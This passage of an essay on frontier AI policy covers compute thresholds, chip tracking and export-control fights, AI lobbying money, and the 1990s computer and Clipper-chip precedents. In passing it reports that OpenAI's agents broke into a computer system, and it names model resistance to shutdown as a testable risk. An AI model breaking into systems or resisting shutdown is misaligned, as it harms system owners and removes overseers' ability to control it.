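Officials had already used existing law more forcefully. Fortune reports that before the letter appeared, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reports that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Both the suspension and the delay resulted from national-security powers, which officials can use without a new vote in Congress.

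Kingdon's theory offers one reason no frontier law followed. The chip bills had finished texts and committee votes when the Nvidia controversy began, while the FRONTIER Act was still changing months after the Hugging Face attack. People could also dispute what the attack meant, as they could with Three Mile Island. Amodei acknowledged that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that such incidents can be read as uncontrollable technology or as ordinary negligence across the industry. People who blame negligence may be satisfied with better security. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which will further test whether the concern lasts.

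### Governments outside the United States

The European Union adopted its compute threshold after a fight over whether to regulate general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The European Parliament wanted legal duties. The compromise a month later imposed some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

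Very few models exceeded that number then, all from American companies. The strictest rules therefore placed little immediate burden on European firms, which probably made the rules easier to accept. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve the classification. These provisions make the rule easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended, but they also give companies a continuing reason to lobby. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed the same 10^25 FLOP threshold for American rules in June 2026, combined with tests based on a company's revenue or research spending.

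In Britain, the advocacy group ControlAI asked legislators one by one to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 from several parties had agreed. In their joint statement, which contains no compute limit, they warn that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. They also ask the Labour government to keep a promise from its 2024 election manifesto, so a legislator could sign without taking a position much stricter than the government's own. No bill had followed by December 2025.

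China's reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, as calling the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and exclude the country from global decisions about AI. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In September, the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. The hotline could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow down or count chips.

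### Whether rivals must be bound too

Some people who want limits distrust the companies that ask for them. One principle of the Declaration would deny AI companies undue influence over the rules that govern them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want Amodei's industry to police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Hot Air, writing from the right, makes the harsher accusation that the auditors would come from organizations tied to Anthropic. A leading company that would benefit from slower rivals resembles a bootlegger in Yandle's theory, and Amodei is openly trying to shape the details. But the theory also predicts that a rule with such a supporter is more likely to last.

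Supporters of preparation can also oppose the limits that are most popular with voters. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to define in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous, and to require any company that crosses that line to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They list broad bans on new data centers as an example of the poorly reasoned policy a public backlash might produce. Sanders wants such a ban because it would hold until Congress had regulated AI. Both sides say they want to reduce the dangers of AI, but their positions are hard to combine in one bill.

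They also disagree about China. MIRI's agreement requires China as a partner from the start, with inspections on both sides. Amodei wants talks with China but would keep denying it chips in the meantime. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Fist and colleagues want to lengthen the American lead to gain time and bargaining power.

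AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with American rules and seeking an international agreement later, the reverse of the order in the group's earlier plan. A country that is twelve months ahead could delay its most advanced models by six months and still lead, as long as its rival didn't steal them or speed up. The argument is weaker if the lead is short or nobody can measure it. Starting with American rules would also bind American companies before their foreign competitors, which is the condition that many supporters of export controls would be least willing to accept.

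## How opponents argue against the limits, and what they spend

Chipmakers and AI investors oppose many kinds of limits on frontier AI by arguing that they would bind American companies before their foreign competitors. This fear also divides the people who want limits. The chipmakers and investors also claim that hardware controls would make chips unsafe, cannot work or would cost jobs. An argument can be strong against one kind of limit and weak against another, so it helps to ask which limit the speaker means.

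### Losing the market to Huawei

Jensen Huang and his allies in Silicon Valley argue that export controls hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that President Trump accepted this argument despite resistance inside his administration. Trade groups warn that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and let Chinese companies take more of the global market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The bills could also hurt AMD, which competes with Nvidia, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that want to build data centers abroad.

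The long-term version of the argument is the most persuasive. A customer who buys from Huawei gives it money to develop better chips, and may not switch back after writing software for Huawei's chips. Controls might then delay China for a few years but leave it with a stronger chip industry.

Whether this happens depends on what limits Chinese chipmakers' sales. Suppose Chinese developers want a million chips in a year and Huawei can make only 600,000. Banning Nvidia's sales would leave them 400,000 short. If Huawei could make the full million but customers preferred Nvidia, the same ban would lose them little computing power, and Huawei would gain the revenue. CAIS Action Fund argues that China cannot yet meet world demand, which is closer to the first case. But Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, so the second case could become more realistic.

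CAIS Action Fund also reverses the argument about other countries. It argues that if nobody can tell where chips end up, the United States can stop smuggling only by refusing to ship to whole regions, which would drive customers to China faster than tracking would. This reply gained some support on 17 November 2026, when the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

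None of this directly concerns a cap on American developers, which opponents reject on the grounds that China would keep training larger models. That objection is hard to reconcile with the argument for selling advanced chips to China. If the chips matter so much that America would lose its lead under a domestic cap, then selling them to China helps China catch up.

Nvidia has since softened its position. On 30 November it said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern". Three days later, Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Senator Jim Banks asked why the company had lobbied against his GAIN AI Act, which would have put American customers first.

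### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025, makes the security case against controls built into chips. Hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars all contain Nvidia processors. If the processors had a hidden kill switch, an attacker who discovered it could disable all those machines, and their owners could not remove it. Nvidia compares building in such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a failed encryption device from the 1990s with a backdoor for the US government.

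These are good reasons to worry about a remote off switch, but the Chip Security Act would not require one, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* pointed out at the time. Nvidia also had foreign customers to reassure. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had announced an investigation into whether someone could track or shut down the H20 chips Nvidia sold there.

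CAIS Action Fund replies that a signal-based location check would place a chip only to within about 50 miles. Companies could add the check through a software update, and it could not read or stop the chip's work. The group quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". But Nvidia's sentence began with "optional", and a check required by law would not be optional. The group also says the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion. The bill's June 2026 version, however, would let the Commerce Department keep such records too.

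Opponents have better grounds for worrying about what would follow the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that the original Senate version required two departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, wants to go further. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 he said he would propose a law requiring advanced chips to verify their licences before they can connect.

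A chip that won't run without a valid licence is close to what Nvidia warned about. Al Ramiah and colleagues' Compute Pause Button would also need limits that the chip's owner can't remove. Nvidia's objection is therefore much stronger against the hardware a worldwide cap would require than against the bill the company opposed.

Some independent experts share part of the concern. Export Compliance Daily reports that technology policy experts expect location tracking to make customers worry about privacy and to lead to more intrusive controls. The think tank CSIS says in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches, but that a poorly calibrated law could still weaken foreign buyers' trust in American chips. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether other countries would accept chips that Washington could track and disable.

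Independent opinion favors the bill's supporters on the narrower technical question of whether location checks can be secure. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think engineers can build the checks without weakening the chips or exposing customers' data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law disagrees, warning that attackers could use the mechanism to locate chips in American military systems. The center also publishes comments by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that opposed the bill, so it may not be fully independent.

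### Whether anyone can track a chip

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called controls infeasible in two senses. When it described tracking requirements as "potentially infeasible," it meant that the technology might not work. Its president, in a letter to congressional leaders about the GAIN AI Act, argued that companies couldn't obey the law as written (Neuffer, 2025).

Under that bill, a company seeking an export licence would have had to certify that no American customer wanted the chips. Neuffer argued that no company could know this, and that any American could block a sale indefinitely by expressing interest. Because manufacturers make many chips to order, the bill might also have counted normal production time as a backlog. He added that the bill covered chips for game consoles and extended restrictions to more than 140 additional countries. Anyone can check these objections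 against the bill, and its sponsors could have fixed several by redrafting.

The technical dispute is harder to settle by reading. In the leading method, a server times a chip's reply and the chip sends a cryptographic proof of its identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Signals in optical fiber travel roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so to place a chip within 50 miles (80 kilometers), the server has to account for a round trip of only about 0.8 milliseconds.

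A chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be near a server in Kuala Lumpur unless someone has copied its secret identity key. But a slow network can make a chip that is in the right place look too far away. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it isn't.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, a problem that better timing wouldn't solve. A chip at the same location in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud service or to a shell company training models for a Chinese firm. Location checks detect chips that move, while the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access is meant to cover chips that stay in place and serve a restricted customer.

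Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

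Foster, as a sponsor, has an interest in the answer, but other evidence supports him. Independent technical experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology already existed. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as conceding that software-based checks were "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes run on H100 chips. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that checking by signal was also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

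Nvidia itself then began to require tracking. In December 2025, it had introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll their chips to be official Nvidia partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) anywhere outside the United States.

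TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse, and in early November the tool did not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government by default.

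The claim that companies cannot track exported chips is now hard to defend, but nobody has yet shown that tracking works at full scale against smugglers trying to defeat it. According to CAIS Action Fund, trade associations wanted proof "at a global deployment scale" before Congress acted. That condition is impossible to meet, because nobody deploys a system worldwide to find out whether it should exist. A gradual start with penalties for evasion would test the technology better than a long study or an immediate universal mandate.

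The industry is divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies supported the Chip Security Act. They expected buyers and officials to trust verified chips more, which would increase sales and speed up export approvals.

### Jobs, growth and the fear of a recession

In November 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks warned that a "reversal" in AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Chipmakers also argue that limits would hurt research. Neuffer wrote that they depend on foreign sales to pay for new designs and American factories, so if they lost those sales, the country would eventually lose its technical lead as well as revenue.

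Sacks's warning applies far more to a national moratorium than to the other limits, since a moratorium would halt construction at once. A training cap might not affect most construction, because companies also need data centers to run existing models and store files. Location checks would cost chipmakers some money, but nobody in this dispute has published a reliable estimate of the amount.

A recession warning can also support the case for limits. If a fall in AI investment would badly hurt the economy, the economy already depends on investors' confidence. House progressives took that view in October 2026, when they introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). By Collingridge's reasoning, this dependence is a reason to decide on limits sooner.

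Local benefits also have to be weighed against what governments give up to get them. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's tax exemption for data centers will soon cost the state about $3.3 billion. A town can gain construction jobs and tax revenue from a project while the state as a whole loses money on it.

### Computing as a right

Some opponents want to restrict the government's power to limit computing before the government uses that power. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, treats owning and lawfully using computers as an exercise of the rights to property and free expression. It requires any state restriction to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and such laws often fail it.

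The Act's supporters argue that people now write, organize and do research on computers, so a government that can ration computing power can also ration speech. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies conservative state legislators with model bills, offers a similar bill for other states. In 2025, Ohio legislators proposed a right to compute as ordinary law, and New Hampshire legislators proposed one as a constitutional amendment.

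This approach particularly disadvantages preemptive limits. A county could defend a restriction on data centers by measuring the strain on its power grid, but a state would have only forecasts and tests to show that a cap on training was "demonstrably" necessary. The Act does leave room for some precaution, since it requires a risk-management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure.

Federal law overrides state law, so the Act can't stop Congress from adopting a cap or the Commerce Department from controlling exports. A later legislature could also repeal it. If many states passed such laws, they would mainly protect companies from state and local limits, the kind voters have supported most often. The speech argument is more convincing for a person with a laptop than for a company with 20,000 chips. A right limited to personal and small-business computing would address much of the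 concern without protecting the largest training runs.

### Unproven harm and self-interested rules

Nvidia long denied that the chip diversion targeted by the Chip Security Act was happening. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that modern AI servers were too big to smuggle. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Taiwanese authorities have since charged several people with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle 74 such servers into China. The US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases.

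By October 2026, Nvidia was making a different claim. It told MIT Technology Review that the diverted chips found by authorities and journalists were negligible beside the computing power China already had, according to Infobae. In Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the company adds that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle because of Huawei's progress. Kellerman cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. They would have provided roughly 10% of the country's capacity for training AI, or as much as 40% on the highest estimates. Even the lower figure, though modest, is not negligible. Both figures could be far off because the trade is hidden.

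Evidence of this kind can settle a dispute about smuggling but not one about losing control of AI. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that fears of AI killing humanity rest on a category error, because a machine has no desires. He also argued that people with these fears offer no testable hypothesis. The first argument is weak, since an agent can break into a computer system without having desires in any human sense, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The second is harder to answer, because a forecast of catastrophe isn't easy to test without allowing the catastrophe. Researchers can, however, test smaller claims that lead up to it, such as whether a model resists shutdown.

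In the same essay, Andreessen applied the story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI and accused some executives of seeking rules that would protect their companies from competition. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing such a strategy. The charge is somewhat plausible for expensive licensing and audits, which large developers can afford more easily than small ones. It is less plausible for thresholds that exempt small developers, or for a cap on the largest training runs, which would restrict the leading companies first.

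Established companies are on both sides of the debate, so their motives can't settle which rules are good. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president pay for campaigns against stricter rules, while Anthropic pays for campaigns in favor of them.

### What the two sides spent

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It started in August 2025 and passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS. Citation Needed, a project that maps these groups from federal filings, reports that the network mainly seeks a federal override of state AI laws, so little of the money was for or against compute limits as such.

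Totals for the network vary because some come from its own announcements and others from filings with the Federal Election Commission. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while HR NEWS reports that the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Transfers within the network can also easily be counted twice. In the spring of 2026, Leading the Future moved $10 million to each of its two affiliates and still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

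The main group on the other side is Public First, whose co-founder Brad Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the three chip bills. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The smaller Guardrails Alliance campaigned against candidates the AI industry supported, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta announced plans for two committees of its own to spend on state elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results for the two largest networks.

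| Group | Position | Reported money | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | One national framework in place of state AI laws | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races undecided |
| Public First and affiliates | Stricter oversight of AI | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against candidates backed by the AI industry | More than $1 million spent | Both candidates it opposed lost |
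| Meta's two committees | Against strict state AI laws | $65 million planned | Not reported |

Olson's theory implied that companies facing limits would organize earlier and outspend their opponents. Leading the Future organized first, but Public First spent at least as much on the elections. Large donors made that spending possible, as Oliver and Marwell's argument allows. The largest donor was an AI company, so the contest was partly between companies with different interests.

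The Campaign Legal Center, which monitors campaign finance, alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies whose official addresses are mail centers. If so, the filings don't show who made most of the advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes the complaint, which covers more than $10 million in the first months of 2026.

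Lobbying spending is even harder to total. Companies disclose how much they spent each quarter and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much went to each bill, so Banks's claim that Nvidia spent $5 million against the GAIN AI Act can't be checked against official reports.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Many of Leading the Future's advertisements don't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the group planned to talk about popular subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, copying the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy. Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative". *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that, on technology, the advertisement referred only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race against China.

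How often people hear an argument mostly shows what its sponsors can afford and believe will help. Nvidia may repeat the warning about Huawei because it persuades a few officials, even if most voters ignore it. A campaign may mention China because the candidate's supporters already agree, in which case the advertisement changes nobody's mind. Researchers would have to test these arguments in experiments like those described earlier to learn whether any of them reduces support for a compute limit.

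### What election money can buy

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but the comparison means little because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The largest loss was in South Carolina, where groups in or close to the network spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, on Republican senator Darline Graham. Democrats did well across the country that day, so she might have lost by more without the money.

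Both networks had done most of their spending by then. HR NEWS cites The Intercept's analysis of federal records, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The same sum can have more effect in a primary because few people vote and the candidates are often little known.

The best-known primary was in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, claims in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had single-digit support before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But the race was crowded and both sides spent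 heavily, so the result can't establish how Bores would have done without the attacks.

The attacks did hurt the attackers. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. Bores later helped found a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation and export restrictions.

Even a losing campaign can serve its sponsors if it frightens other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, argues that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding the subject. Whether it succeeded is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. But Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects that after the midterms, members of Congress will fear voters more than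 the industry's money.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the candidate's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

Opponents of a limit need fewer votes in Congress than its supporters do. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block one, and the president can veto a bill that passes. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Even if the industry lost most of its risky races, it could still keep enough support to block a compute cap or to negotiate weaker terms in exchange for its consent.

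## Earlier controls on computers and encryption

Opponents of hardware limits have argued for at least thirty years that the limits go out of date and that foreign customers won't trust controlled hardware. American computer makers made the first argument against export limits on fast computers in the 1990s. Technology companies and civil libertarians made the second against the Clipper chip, an encryption device that Nvidia now cites as a warning. The government largely gave way in both disputes, but only some of its reasons apply to AI chips.

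### A speed limit for exported computers

Before the 1990s, the world had few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. The US government controlled their export because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

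Exporters calculated this theoretical rating from a computer's design, without running a program on it. The rating depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between processors or to and from memory, so two computers with the same rating could do very different amounts of useful work. Experts whom the Defense Department convened in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

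In 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The third tier held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and most of the later argument was about this tier. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in these countries. Military buyers there faced a lower limit until August 2000.

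| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years. A single H100 performs roughly 5,000 times as many operations a second as the 2002 limit allowed, although the two ratings count operations differently.

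### How long one limit lasted

The government raised the limit so often because ordinary chips kept catching up with it. *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, explains how officials chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers had told them that an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2001, so the officials set the limit slightly higher.

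Figures from the time give a rough idea of how long that limit could last:

- In mid-1999, a desktop chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip ran at between 3,000 and 4,000.
- Taking 3,500 as the later figure, speed grew 2.7-fold in about 13 months, which means it doubled every nine months.
- A business computer with four of the newer chips would reach about 4 × 3,500 = 14,000 MTOPS, half the limit.
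- One more doubling would bring an ordinary four-chip computer up to the limit, so 28,000 MTOPS would last about nine months.

President Clinton raised the limit after five months. The estimate may overstate how fast chips improved, because it compares a typical chip in 1999 with the fastest one in 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson put new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which implies that performance doubled every 19 to 27 months from 1999. At that pace the limit would have lasted about two years, which is still a short time for a rule that officials had to justify to Congress each time they revised it.

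Buyers could also get around the limit by connecting many uncontrolled computers into a cluster and dividing a problem among them. By 2000, clusters built from parts that anyone could buy reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

Officials disagreed about how far a cluster could replace a single powerful computer. Operating a cluster was harder than building one, since the owner had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did automatically. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters didn't match the performance of a single powerful computer. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, though sometimes more slowly.

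### Congress tightens the rules

After the United States relaxed its controls on computer exports in 1996, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed. Investigators also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which returned it in November 1997.

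That same month, Congress tightened the rules through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998:

- An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and any objection meant that the exporter needed a licence.
- American officials had to check the computer at the customer's site after delivery.
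- A president who wanted to raise the limit had to report to Congress on foreign supplies of comparable computers, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. The new notification level took effect six months later, a delay that Congress had cut to 60 days by 2001.

The harm that prompted the act was only partly visible. Members of Congress could name the laboratories that had received American computers, but any improvement in nuclear weapons would have taken place inside secret programs. Much as Kingdon's theory would predict, the discovery of the diversions gave lawmakers a reason to act, and the yearly defense bill let them do so quickly.

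The checks that Congress required were difficult to carry out. China didn't allow any until 1998 and then controlled the schedule, so about 700 were still outstanding by January 2002. Even a completed check showed inspectors only where a computer was, not what its owner had been calculating.

### The industry's case and the auditors' reply

Computer makers argued, much as chipmakers do today, that the limits shifted sales to foreign competitors and would eventually cause the United States to lose its technical lead. In August 2001, an alliance called the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports asked the government to raise the limit again. Industry representatives told defense officials that in early 2002 companies would put large numbers of servers on the market that contained 32 of Intel's Itanium processors and ran at close to 190,000 MTOPS.

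President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 in January 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO then checked the industry's forecast by calling the ten companies that the president's report had listed as makers of such servers. Only Unisys was producing them. Some of the others said they had no plans to, because there was no software or demand for servers that powerful.

The loss of business also looked small. In 2001, exporters applied for 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these computers to China, Russia or India that year. Even in 2004, China took only about 3% of American exports of computers and components. The industry might answer that China was its long-term market, and later growth there supported that argument more than sales at the time did.

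The auditors found that successive administrations had not examined the harm either. The report that justified the 28,000 limit discussed 22 military uses of computers below that speed, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the 190,000 figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Yet an Energy Department study had concluded in 2001 that computers above 10,000 MTOPS could significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

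GAO agreed with the industry that controls on individual machines no longer worked, but thought the government was removing them without finding out what would follow. In its reply, the State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but maintained that nobody could control these computers any longer.

Clinton and Bush both sided with the manufacturers, largely accepting their arguments about competition and uncontrollable technology, but members of Congress who worried about the spread of weapons defended the 1998 act. Clinton recommended repealing its computer provisions as he left office, but the House rejected repeal by 217 to 207 in May 2003. The law stayed in place while higher limits exempted more and more computers from it.

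The act also kept MTOPS in use after it had become obsolete. The auditors, the think tank CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, all called for an end to the measure. CSIS thought no technical measure would work and wanted to abolish the computer controls as well. But the Commerce Department pointed out that the law required MTOPS. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, adopted a different formula based on trillions of operations a second. A compute threshold written into law could become obsolete in the same way if Congress let officials change the number but not how compute is measured.

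### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993, the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorization. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a compromise between privacy and law enforcement. The method, called key escrow, can be understood in three steps:

1. The manufacturer deposited two secret numbers for each chip, one in each of two separate databases. Together they formed the key to that chip.
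2. At the start of a call, the device sent along a copy of the temporary key that scrambled the conversation. As Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains, the copy was itself encrypted with a key known to the government.
3. Police with a court order could obtain both numbers, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

Companies and individuals could choose whether to use the chip. The government hoped to create a market for it by buying it, and the Attorney General planned to purchase several thousand devices. Officials kept the encryption method secret but offered to let outside experts examine it.

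Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the design the next year. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would not help an outsider break into a call, but it would let two users hold a conversation that the police couldn't unscramble. They could keep the chip's strong encryption while avoiding the surveillance the government had built it to allow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) defended the design, saying that it still met its basic objective and was the only technology of its kind.

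The Clipper chip was meant to prevent harm that was largely in the future. The 1993 announcement warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use encryption, but it didn't describe any investigation that encryption had defeated. Critics could point to the government's plan to hold the keys to private conversations, which was more definite than the harm described in the announcement.

Opposition began on the first day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, published its analysis that afternoon, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility called for a public debate. Industry executives feared that a federal standard would become mandatory for private companies or exported devices. The White House had given them some reason to worry. When asked whether it might restrict stronger encryption by law if its voluntary plan failed, it left the question to a later policy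 review.

Inside Sources' *The Battle Over Encryption Backdoors Started in the 90s* (2015) describes an alliance of privacy activists, technical experts, business leaders and politicians from both parties. Like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, the members had different reasons, but they opposed a control instead of demanding one.

The government eventually dropped key escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* notes that the decisive reason is unknown, but argues that it was the industry's warning about the global growth of American technology companies. This is plausible, because court orders and divided keys at least addressed the privacy objection but gave foreign companies no reason to let Washington hold their keys. But the companies and activists were campaigning at the same time, so their influence is hard to separate.

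### Encryption crosses the border

The United States also restricted the export of strong encryption by classifying it as a munition. The Clinton administration began to relax these rules in 1996, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Many members of Congress wanted to go further. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) reports strong support in the late 1990s for the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which would have protected the right to use strong encryption but never became law.

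By about 2000, the administration had loosened the export rules and stopped pressing for domestic controls, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. The winning argument combined commerce with security. Businesses wanted to sell over the internet, and their customers needed encryption to pay safely, so restricting encryption to protect the public could also expose people to theft.

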